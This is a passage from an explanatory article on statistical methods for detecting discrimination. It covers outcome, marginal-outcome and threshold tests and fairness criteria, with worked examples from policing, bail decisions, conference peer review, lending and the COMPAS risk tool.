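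More recent figures show that the verdict can depend on which searches and agencies an auditor combines. According to the California Policy Lab, officers across all California agencies in 2023 searched 19% of the Black people and 14% of the Hispanic people they stopped, and a smaller share of the white people. Searches of white people had the highest success rate, at 30%. These totals point to a lower threshold for both minority groups. *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed*, a brief from the Public Policy Institute of California, accounted for differences between stops and looked at types of agency separately. In 2023, police departments searched Black people more often than white people and also found contraband in a larger share of those searches, so the test is inconclusive for them.

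The California Attorney General's *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report* gives 2024 figures for searches based only on the person's consent. Officers have the most discretion in these searches, and 20% of them found contraband. The success rate was lower for Black people than for white people, but officers also used these searches least often in stops of Black and Native American people. An outcome test alone would indicate a lower standard for searching Black people, while the robust test is inconclusive.

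Knox (2025) applied the same reasoning in *Declaration of Dean Knox, Ph.D*, an expert report for drivers suing over traffic stops in Chicago. Knox found that police were more likely to search Black and Latino drivers than white drivers after a stop, and less likely to find contraband when they did. The results for frisks were similar. Knox calls this "consistent with officers employing a lower standard of suspicion". Under the MLRP, the theorem would support a firmer conclusion. However, the police failed to report at least 42% of their traffic stops to the state in 2024, so a search rate based on the state's records could be wrong.

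None of these results shows how much lower the standard was, because the sizes of the two gaps don't reliably indicate the difference in thresholds. If the example lender's threshold for A is 0.5, repayment rates differ by 2 points when B's threshold is 0.7 and by 24 points when it is 0.3, although the thresholds differ by 0.2 in both cases. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps generally mean more discrimination, but say that a rigorous measure would probably need further assumptions about the distributions.

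### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

In academic publishing, unlike in lending and policing, an auditor can often see how rejected cases turned out, because authors publish many rejected papers elsewhere. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapts the robust outcome test to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public, including those of rejected papers.

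Reviewers at ICLR score each paper, and an area chair decides whether to accept it. The researchers studied 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, whose average scores were close to the level at which half of papers are accepted. They examined three possible disadvantages: having no author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions, coming from a country outside the "WEIRD" group (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and having at least one author with a name that software classifies as female.

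Only the first group had a consistently lower acceptance rate. Among papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate for those without a top-25 author was 0.5 percentage points lower in one half of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. A stricter test, which randomly reshuffled the institutional labels, could not distinguish these gaps from chance. But the researchers had registered a plan to repeat the comparison on the 2026 conference. The gap there was 2.8 points and passed the stricter test ($p = 0.033$).

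If area chairs demanded more of these papers, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards. The researchers measured success in five ways: citations, how far a paper disrupted earlier work, two measures of novelty, and, for rejected papers, the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them. None of the resulting 27 tests across the three groups showed a significant advantage for a group that also had a consistently lower acceptance rate. Accepted papers without a top-25 author received slightly fewer citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, by 0.07 standard deviations.

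The results by country show why the second comparison is useful. Accepted papers from outside the WEIRD countries received significantly more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores, which would be evidence of a higher bar under a plain outcome test. But area chairs accepted submissions from outside those countries slightly more often, so the robust test is inconclusive. For gender, the acceptance gap changed direction between the two halves of the data, and the researchers could not reliably estimate the margin of error for citations.

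Ibrahim and colleagues describe their design as "inspired by" the robust test because it departs from the theorem in three ways:

- They compare acceptance rates among papers with similar scores, fields and lengths, while the theorem uses raw rates.
- They measure success by what happened to a paper later, while the theorem uses the outcome that the decision maker was trying to achieve.
- They also test the rejected papers, which the theorem does not cover.

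The first departure probably makes little difference to the comparison of institutions, since the raw acceptance gap among borderline papers is in the same direction. Testing rejected papers is also reasonable in principle. A decision maker who accepts papers above a threshold rejects those below it, so the mirror image of the two-case proof holds if everyone's outcome is visible. Authors revise rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, which complicates the test, but controlling for the extent of revision barely changed the results.

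The choice of outcomes is a more serious problem. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere. That would make accepted papers from other institutions look worse than they are, and could hide the fact that they were held to a higher standard. The researchers adjusted for how widely the authors' earlier work had been cited, but they acknowledge that prestige can affect several of their measures in other ways.

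The researchers also checked the MLRP with an index of how much more informative reviewers' scores would have to be for one group than for the other to change the result. The actual difference was far smaller. They describe the index as heuristic, and it adds little here because the MLRP protects against false findings of discrimination, and this study found none.

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and area chairs, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. Among papers posted early, those without a top-25 author had an acceptance rate 3.4 points lower than others with the same scores. Among papers not posted early, the gap was 0.2 points. One explanation is that area chairs recognised some papers and used the authors' institutions as a clue to quality. If the clue were accurate, they could apply a single threshold to every paper's true chance of success and still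 accept fewer papers from lesser-known institutions. The robust test would correctly find no double standard, even though anonymous review is meant to stop area chairs from using that clue.

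## Can an auditor measure the threshold itself?

An auditor can sometimes tell from the two rates which group faces the higher threshold, but not how high either threshold is. An auditor who could identify the marginal cases could measure both thresholds, because borrowers right at the threshold $t_g$ repay at a rate of $t_g$. This is true whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so the auditor would not need to assume the MLRP. Researchers call a comparison of these rates between groups a marginal outcome test, and the hard part of running one is finding the marginal cases.

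### Just above an algorithm's cut-off

When an algorithm scores applicants and approves everyone who reaches a cut-off, the marginal cases are the people who only just reached it. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, propose comparing the outcomes of these people by group. If $S$ is the score and $c$ is the cut-off, the algorithm passes when

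$$E[Y \mid G=A,\, S=c] = E[Y \mid G=B,\, S=c].$$

If the cut-offs differ, the auditor compares the groups, each at its own cut-off. The table shows the test results for the example lender. In the first two rows, the scores equal the true repayment probabilities. In the third row, the scores are 0.2 too low for everyone in group B, as with the faulty credit score in the first section.

| Rule | A: marginal borrowers who repaid | B: marginal borrowers who repaid | A: all borrowers | B: all borrowers |
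|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 210 of 300 (70%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 81.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 for everyone, B's scores too low | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 74.4% | 76.7% |

The marginal borrowers' repayment rates equal the true thresholds in every row. In the third row, they differ by the full 20 points that the faulty scores create, while the rates for all borrowers differ by only 2 points.

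The auditor needs each person's score, group and outcome, but not the rest of the file, which risk-adjusted regression would require. The auditor also needs a lot of people near the cut-off. Real scores take many values, and few borrowers have exactly the lowest passing score, so DiCiccio and colleagues take a weighted average of outcomes above the cut-off:

$$\hat{m}_g = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\, K\!\left(\frac{S_i - c}{h}\right)}{\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{S_i - c}{h}\right)}.$$

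The sums run over the approved members of group $g$. The function $K$ gives less weight to people further above the cut-off, and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A large $h$ brings back infra-marginality by including people who passed easily, while a small $h$ leaves few people to average. Even with 200 marginal borrowers from A and 300 from B, chance would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points.

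Repeated records from the same person can also distort the result. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated 50,000 records for each of two groups, then added 10,000 records from ten unusually successful people to the group with the lower success rates. That group appeared to do better at most scores when they treated every record as independent, but the original pattern returned when they gave each person equal weight.

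If the marginal rates differ, the lender can raise the cut-off for the group whose marginal borrowers repay less often, or lower it for the other group. Past loans show what raising a cut-off would do. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest temporarily lowering a cut-off to learn what that would do.

### The threshold test

Police officers do not write down a score before they search a car. Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate officers' thresholds from the search rates and success rates of many police departments. The test uses only group totals from each department, but it makes strong assumptions about the distributions.

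In their model, each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband comes from a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve is determined by the average chance, $\phi$, and a number $\lambda$ that is larger when drivers' chances cluster more tightly around the average. Officers in department $d$ search every driver from group $g$ whose chance is at least $t_{gd}$.

Each group in each department therefore has three unknowns, $\phi$, $\lambda$ and $t$, but the records supply only two rates. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. The researchers close the gap by assuming that

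$$\log\frac{\phi_{gd}}{1-\phi_{gd}} = \phi_g + \phi_d, \qquad \log \lambda_{gd} = \lambda_g + \lambda_d.$$

Each group and each department contributes a fixed amount. For example, if one group's average odds of carrying contraband are twice another's in one department, they must be twice as high in every department. This leaves 606 unknowns. The model is Bayesian, so the researchers start with a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and use the data to narrow it. When a department has few stops of a group, its estimates also rely on data from the other departments.

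Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

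The robust outcome test gives the same result on these totals for Black and Hispanic drivers, but is inconclusive for Asian drivers. The threshold test also estimates that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers at about half the chance of contraband they required for white drivers.

The threshold test also gives an answer where the two rates conflict. Both rates suggested a lower threshold for Black drivers than for white drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, and they pointed in opposite directions in 42. The threshold test estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly all of them. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more of these drivers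 had a high chance of carrying contraband. This explanation has some independent support. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and 52% of such searches succeeded.

All of this depends on the assumed form of the distributions. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and 39% and 44% of those searches succeed. These four figures fit thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if blue drivers' chances are much more spread out. The robust test would be right in the first case, where the MLRP holds, and wrong in the second, where it fails. The threshold test can distinguish such cases only because of the link it assumes between departments.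 The fitted model reproduced the real search rates almost perfectly and the success rates to within about 3 points, but a model with different curves and thresholds might do so too.

When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found little difference in thresholds, as expected. The ranking of the groups also held when they let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for Black drivers. The order barely changed, but the gap between white and Black drivers grew from 8 points to 32, so the estimated size of the double standard depends heavily on which searches are included.

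The model also assumes one threshold per group within each department, so its results, like those of the robust test, can reflect differences in policing between neighbourhoods. They can also mislead if officers search more readily when they suspect more serious contraband and if those stops more often involve Black drivers.

### Lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and this offers a way to find marginal cases without assuming a particular curve. Suppose that two judges each see 1,000 white defendants. The strict judge releases 600, and police rearrest 90 of them before trial. The lenient judge releases 700, and police rearrest 110. If the two sets of defendants are alike, the lenient judge has released the same kinds of people as the strict judge plus another 100, who account for the other 20 rearrests. The marginal rearrest rate is

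$$\frac{0.110-0.090}{0.700-0.600} = 20\%.$$

Across everyone released, the rates are 15.0% and 15.7%, which says little about the defendants on whom the judges disagreed.

The calculation has two main conditions. First, a judge must affect rearrests only through the decision to release or detain. Second, within each race, the lenient judge must release everyone whom the strict judge would release. If the judges disagree about who is dangerous, the extra rearrests do not come from one clear set of marginal defendants.

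In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied this idea to about 256,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami. Philadelphia's seven bail judges rotated through shifts, and 170 judges in Miami took turns at weekend hearings. The researchers measured how lenient each judge was with white and with Black defendants, then estimated how rearrests changed with leniency.

Marginal white defendants had a rearrest rate of 23.6%, compared with 1.4% for marginal Black defendants. If success means release without a rearrest, these figures correspond to thresholds of 76.4% for white defendants and 98.6% for Black defendants. The gap of 22.2 points is statistically significant ($p = 0.027$) but imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 2.5 to 42 points. A second method, which gives every judge equal weight but requires more assumptions, produced a gap of 23.1 points.

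An auditor could not have found this from the ordinary rates. Judges detained Black defendants 2.4 percentage points more often than white defendants, but police rearrested released Black defendants 1.9 points more often than released white defendants. The robust outcome test is therefore inconclusive, and a plain outcome test would suggest that judges were harder on white defendants. Arnold and colleagues also ran the Knowles, Persico and Todd test and the Anwar and Fang test on the same data, and found no bias with either.

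The estimates do not fit a simple threshold, however. If judges released only Black defendants below a certain true risk, the marginal ones would be the riskiest of those released. But the marginal Black defendants had a rearrest rate of 1.4%, compared with 17.8% for all defendants in the data. Arnold and colleagues conclude that judges made large errors, with all of them releasing some fairly risky Black defendants but disagreeing about others who were much less risky. The 98.6% is therefore better read as a sign that judges detained low-risk Black defendants than as a standard they applied consistently.

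Arnold and colleagues think the likely cause was stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants. The bias was similar among White and Black judges, which is hard to explain by hostility, and smaller among full-time and experienced judges.

This method requires a record of who decided each case, many decision makers with different tendencies, and near-random assignment of cases. Few lenders or employers could supply all three, but bail courts elsewhere can. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses near-random assignment in New York City's courts to study a broader kind of disparity.

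### When judges weigh more than risk

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that marginal outcomes may not reveal bias even if the researcher knows them perfectly. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A judge weighs a defendant's risk of misconduct against the harm of detention, such as the loss of a job.
2. The harm varies between defendants, so the highest risk that the judge will accept varies too.
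3. An unbiased judge accepts the same risk from Black and white defendants who are otherwise alike.
4. The marginal defendants of the two races may not be otherwise alike.
5. Their average risk can therefore differ even though the judge is unbiased.

Suppose a judge accepts a risk of up to 30% from defendants who have jobs and up to 10% from those who do not, regardless of race. Of 50 marginal white defendants, 40 have jobs, so the group's average risk is 26%. Of 50 marginal Black defendants, 10 have jobs, so the group's average risk is 14%. The test finds a 12-point gap and wrongly indicates bias against Black defendants.

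The error can also go the other way. Suppose the judge is biased against Black defendants and accepts a risk of only 25% from those with jobs and 5% from those without. If 40 of the 50 marginal Black defendants have jobs but only 10 of the 50 marginal white defendants do, the average risk is 21% for the Black defendants and 14% for the white defendants. The test then indicates bias against white defendants.

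In both examples, employment could be equally common among Black and white defendants overall. The problem arises because risk is distributed differently among Black defendants than among white defendants, which changes who is at the margin. Canay and colleagues stress that a factor can therefore invalidate the test even if it is uncorrelated with race. For example, a judge's prejudice against overweight defendants could invalidate it.

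Arnold and colleagues had considered whether judges pursue other aims. They found similar results when they counted missed court dates as well as rearrests. They also pointed out that bias was greater among inexperienced judges, and that there is little reason to think other aims vary with experience. These arguments make some explanations less likely. But they mostly address aims correlated with race, and Canay and colleagues show that ruling those out is not enough.

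The test is valid if the highest acceptable risk depends only on the judge and the defendant's race. Canay and colleagues consider this a demanding condition. Under it, judges cannot give weight to how serious a new crime would be, although their instructions tell them to, and their errors in predicting risk can vary only with race. If the condition holds, marginal defendants should become steadily riskier as judges become more lenient. Researchers can check this, and the estimates for Philadelphia and Miami do not appear to follow the pattern.

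The same problem can arise in lending. A bank that charges some customers higher interest can accept a lower chance of repayment from them, so marginal repayment rates may differ between groups even if marginal profits are the same. Profit figures would again solve the problem, but for bail decisions no single measure covers everything a judge may properly consider.

### Hull's definition of bias

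Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by using the test for a different purpose. Hull counts any departure from accurate statistical discrimination as racial bias. Under accurate statistical discrimination, a judge correctly predicts misconduct from race and some other information, $I$, and releases everyone whose predicted risk is at most $t$.

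With that definition, the argument for the test is short. If the predictions are accurate, then among defendants of either race with a predicted risk of exactly $t$, a share $t$ will commit misconduct:

$$\Pr\big(Y=1 \,\big|\, \Pr(Y=1 \mid G, I) = t,\; G=g\big) = t.$$

Here $Y=1$ means misconduct. Unequal marginal outcomes prove that the judge did not apply a single threshold to accurate predictions. The researcher doesn't have to know what $I$ contains, which matters because judges differ in what they notice. A judge who overlooks some of the evidence but applies a single threshold to accurate predictions from the rest will still have equal marginal outcomes.

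The judge who accepts more risk from defendants with jobs will fail the test, because that judge does not rank people by risk alone. Hull agrees with Canay and colleagues that marginal outcomes differ here, but they disagree about whether to call the difference bias. For Hull, a failed test can reflect racial preferences, mistaken beliefs, or an aim other than the one in the judge's official mandate. An auditor would still have to rule out mistaken beliefs and a different aim before accusing a judge of prejudice.

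An auditor can narrow the explanations by checking how marginal risk changes with leniency. Hull proves that if marginal risk rises steadily for each race, the judge's decisions are indistinguishable from those of someone who predicts risk accurately and applies one threshold per race. If it does not, the judge must have mistaken beliefs or other aims, whether or not the marginal outcomes are equal. The Philadelphia and Miami estimates suggest mistaken beliefs or other aims, which agrees with Arnold and colleagues' own explanation.

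Passing the test does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose officers randomly search 5% of white drivers and 10% of Black drivers, and that 30% of each group has contraband. An extra search would succeed 30% of the time in either group, so the marginal outcomes are equal. Yet a Black driver is twice as likely to be searched as an equally suspicious white driver. Hull notes that Feigenberg and Miller found something close to this among Texas state troopers.

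Much of the dispute disappears when an algorithm compares one score with one cut-off. The auditor knows that nothing else influenced the decision, so unequal marginal outcomes must mean that the same score corresponds to different chances of success in the two groups. The objection applies again if the score combines several aims. Social media companies, for example, often rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, clicks and comments. An auditor who looked only at clicks could find a gap that the other parts of the score explain. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore test the combined score against the same weighted sum of actual outcomes.

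### Rules that people adapt to

So far, each person's chance of success has been fixed before the decision. In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) study institutions that announce a rule in advance, knowing that people will change their behaviour in response. They show that such an institution may choose a rule that fails the marginal outcome test even if it has no preference between groups.

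Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it would normally lend to anyone with at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. Before applications open, it considers a stricter cut-off for group B that would exclude 100 applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying. Excluding them would forgo an expected profit of 60 − 40 = 20. But the stricter cut-off would also lead 15 other applicants, whom the lender would still approve, to save more and repay instead of defaulting. That would add 15 × 2 = 30, so the lender adopts the stricter cut-off. If a stricter cut-off would not change group A's behaviour, the lender keeps their cut-off at 0.5. The marginal borrowers from A and B then repay at different rates, although the lender values a repaid loan from either group equally.

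More generally, if a repaid loan earns $w$ and a default costs $\ell$, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive for the best cut-off puts the marginal success rate at

$$m_g = \frac{\ell}{w+\ell} + \frac{\pi_g'\, B_g}{(w+\ell)\,N_g}.$$

The first term is the break-even rate, which is the same for every group. In the second term, $\pi_g'$ is how fast the share of good payers in the group grows as the cut-off rises, $B_g$ is the lender's average gain when one applicant becomes a good payer, and $N_g$ measures how many applicants are near the cut-off. If people do not respond to the cut-off, $\pi_g'$ is zero and the marginal rates should be equal across groups.

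The ordinary test can fail only when both parts of the set-up hold. It works if behaviour is already fixed. It also works if people adapt but the institution does not commit to a rule. For example, a police officer may decide at the roadside whether a search is worthwhile. By then, the driver has already chosen whether to carry drugs, so being stricter with this driver cannot change that choice.

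An institution that uses an algorithm often commits to a rule, choosing it once and then applying it to everyone. Lee and colleagues mention automated loan decisions and résumé-screening software. But their result applies only if applicants know enough about the rule to respond, have time to change their real chance of success, and belong to groups that respond differently. The institution must also have considered those responses when it set the cut-offs. A lender that trains a model on past repayments and approves everyone above the break-even point has not considered them, so the ordinary test remains suitable.

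Even where the result applies, the lender in the example has a double standard, because it refuses members of B who are as likely to repay as members of A it accepts. The marginal outcome test correctly measures this difference in standards. It would mislead only an auditor who took the difference as proof of prejudice or error.

Lee and colleagues propose a corrected test that adds the second term to the comparison to tell whether incentives justify the difference. The test requires the rates at which the lender refuses good payers and approves bad ones, and an estimate of how many people would change their behaviour if the cut-off moved slightly. An auditor might get that estimate by comparing similar lenders with slightly different cut-offs, but Lee and colleagues expect it to be difficult.

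## How do the two rates relate to calibration, equalised odds and other fairness criteria?

The tests described so far look for thresholds that differ between groups. Many computer scientists who work on fair algorithms instead define fairness as some statistic being equal across groups. Two of these definitions use the decision rate and the success rate, and a decision maker who applies a single threshold to everyone can fail both.

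### Four criteria in symbols

Demographic parity requires equal decision rates:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

Predictive parity requires equal success rates:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1,\, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1,\, G=B).$$

An unadjusted benchmark test is therefore a check for demographic parity, and an outcome test is a check for predictive parity.

Calibration is a property of a score, not of the decisions that follow from it. A score $S$ is calibrated if

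$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=g) = s$$

for every score $s$ and every group $g$. Among applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70% of each group would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel require only that the share be the same in every group, which suits scores that are not probabilities, such as ratings from 1 to 10. DiCiccio and colleagues call that weaker condition predictive parity, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

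Equalised odds compares people with the same outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

For $y=1$, each side is a true positive rate, the share who get loans among people who would repay. For $y=0$, each side is a false positive rate, the share who get loans among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a looser criterion that requires only equal true positive rates.

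For a refused applicant, $Y$ is the outcome if they had received a loan. An auditor therefore needs actual or estimated outcomes for refused applicants to check equalised odds.

### The example lender fails three of the four

Suppose the example lender's score is each applicant's true repayment probability, so the score is calibrated, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. It refuses 100 applicants from group A, of whom 30 would have repaid, and 400 from group B, of whom 120 would have repaid.

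| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Decision rate | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Success rate | 670 of 900 (74.4%) | 380 of 600 (63.3%) |
| True positive rate | 670 of 700 (95.7%) | 380 of 500 (76%) |
| False positive rate | 230 of 300 (76.7%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

The lender applies the same standard to both groups, yet it fails demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute such failures to infra-marginality, which affects the success rate and both error rates. B's good payers get loans less often because a larger share of them have files that look like those of bad risks. Of B's 500 good payers, 120 score 0.3, compared with 30 of A's 700.

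### Why the criteria conflict

A short calculation links these rates. Let $b$ be a group's base rate and $q$ its success rate. The share of the group who get loans and repay is $b \times \text{TPR}$, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every borrower who repays, $(1-q)/q$ borrowers default. The share of the group who get loans and default is therefore $b \times \text{TPR} \times (1-q)/q$. Dividing by $1-b$, the share of the group who would default, gives the false positive rate:

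$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-q}{q} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

For group A, this is $(0.7/0.3) \times (230/670) \times 0.957 = 0.767$, as in the table.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict. If two groups have the same success rate but different base rates, then $b/(1-b)$ differs while $(1-q)/q$ does not, so the groups cannot have both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if every selected person succeeds, which makes both false positive rates zero.

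The identity also shows why an auditor cannot tell from the two rates alone whether a lender meets equalised odds. The auditor can work out how many borrowers repaid and how many defaulted, but not the base rate, because no one knows how many refused applicants would have repaid. In group B, 380 borrowers repaid and the lender refused 400 people, so anywhere from 380 to 780 of the 1,000 applicants might be good payers. The true positive rate could therefore be anything from 49% to 100%.

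*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. The result concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated, people who would succeed have the same average score in group A as in group B, and people who would fail also have the same average score in A as in B. The example lender's score meets only the first condition. Good payers average 0.757 in A and 0.58 in B, and bad payers average 0.567 in A and 0.42 in B.

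To see why the conditions conflict, let $y$ be the average score of people who would succeed and $x$ the average score of people who would fail. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

$$b\,y + (1-b)\,x = b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $b$ is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when $y=1$ and $x=0$. The score must then be 1 for everyone who will succeed and 0 for everyone who will fail. All three conditions can therefore hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

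Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but do not guarantee it. In an earlier example, half of each group would repay, but the lender's probabilities were 0.9 or 0.1 for one group and 0.6 or 0.4 for the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rates are 90% and 60%. The lender could equalise them by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but that score would be useless for choosing borrowers.

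### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and had checked who was arrested again within two years. The next table is based on counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treated a rating of 5 or more ("medium" or "high" in COMPAS's labels) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The decision here is a burden, and it succeeds if the person is arrested again.

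| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Decision rate: rated 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Success rate: new arrest among those rated 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate: rated 5 or more among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate: rated 5 or more among those with a new arrest | 72.0% | 52.3% |

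ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to Black defendants almost twice as often as to white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the success rates were similar, so a rating of 5 or more meant much the same thing for both races. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the score was calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants, especially those the tool wrongly labels as future criminals.

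Both sides were roughly right about the facts, and Chouldechova's identity explains how that was possible. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same success rate (63.0%) and true positive rate (72.0%) as Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%, still 17 points below the rate for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

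The robust outcome test is inconclusive for COMPAS because it gave Black defendants higher-risk ratings more often, and those ratings also proved right slightly more often. The 4-point gap in success rates is about as large as chance might produce ($p = 0.05$).

An error in how ProPublica's journalists built their data set also inflated the success rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. Extra reoffenders cannot change the false positive rate, which covers only people who did not reoffend. If the error inflated the number of reoffenders by the same proportion in each group, the true success rates would be roughly 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

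COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex than by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of at least 7 would therefore detain women at a lower true risk than men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

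### Calibrated scores can still disadvantage a group

A lender can exclude people by using a score that is calibrated but coarse. Suppose the example lender wants to refuse more of B's applicants without using a different cut-off. It keeps the accurate scores for A but merges the 900 applicants from B who score below 0.9 into one category. Of these, 410 would repay, so the lender gives all 900 a score of 0.456. The score is still calibrated, and the cut-off is still 0.5 for everyone. But the lender now refuses 200 applicants from B with a 0.7 chance of repaying and 300 with a 0.5 chance, while it lends to everyone from A with the same chances.

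In effect, B's threshold is now 0.9. The robust outcome test would detect this, because only 10% of B's applicants get loans, compared with 90% of A's, and 90% of B's borrowers repay, compared with 74.4% of A's. The test could miss other mergers. If the lender merged only B's applicants at 0.3 and 0.7, all 600 would score 0.433 and the lender would refuse them. B's decision rate would be 40% and its success rate 60%, both lower than A's, so the test would be inconclusive.

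Redlining by neighbourhood worked similarly. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers can cause the same harm by accident if they leave out useful predictors. Coarse scores can also favour a group. If the average white defendant is low-risk, a tool that gives every white defendant the group's average score will lead judges to release all of them, including the high-risk ones.

Broad categories can also hide a double standard. Suppose the lender reports only whether an applicant is a "good" risk. In A, it gives this grade to everyone who scores at least 0.5, but in B, it gives it to everyone who scores at least 0.7 and only 27 of the 300 who score 0.5. In both groups, 74% of the "good" applicants repay, so the grade appears to mean the same thing.

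The weaker version of calibration, which only compares people with equal scores, is even easier to evade. DiCiccio and colleagues imagine a lender whose default scores are all below 0.5 for men and at least 0.5 for women. No man and woman have the same score, so the condition holds whatever their actual default rates. They therefore also require that people with higher scores in one group not have lower outcome rates than people with lower scores in the other.

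### The case for a single threshold

Researchers disagree about which criterion best captures equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a decision maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone. Long (2020) reaches a similar view in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing from moral philosophy.

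If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%. Any other rule that prevents as much crime has to detain more people. The right threshold is the same for both groups if errors do equal harm in both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with the Broward data. They suppose that courts should detain defendants with at least a 25% risk of violent rearrest. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the added danger would fall mainly on Black communities.

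Long's argument is about what a wrongly graded student can complain about. A teacher grades two sections of a class. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while the second has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, two of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. In both sections 80% of the Bs are correct, but 10% of the students who deserved an A in the first section got a B, compared with 40% in the second. Long argues that a wronged student in the second section has no reason to wish to be in the first, because any B there would also have had a 20% chance of being wrong, and so the student can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section.

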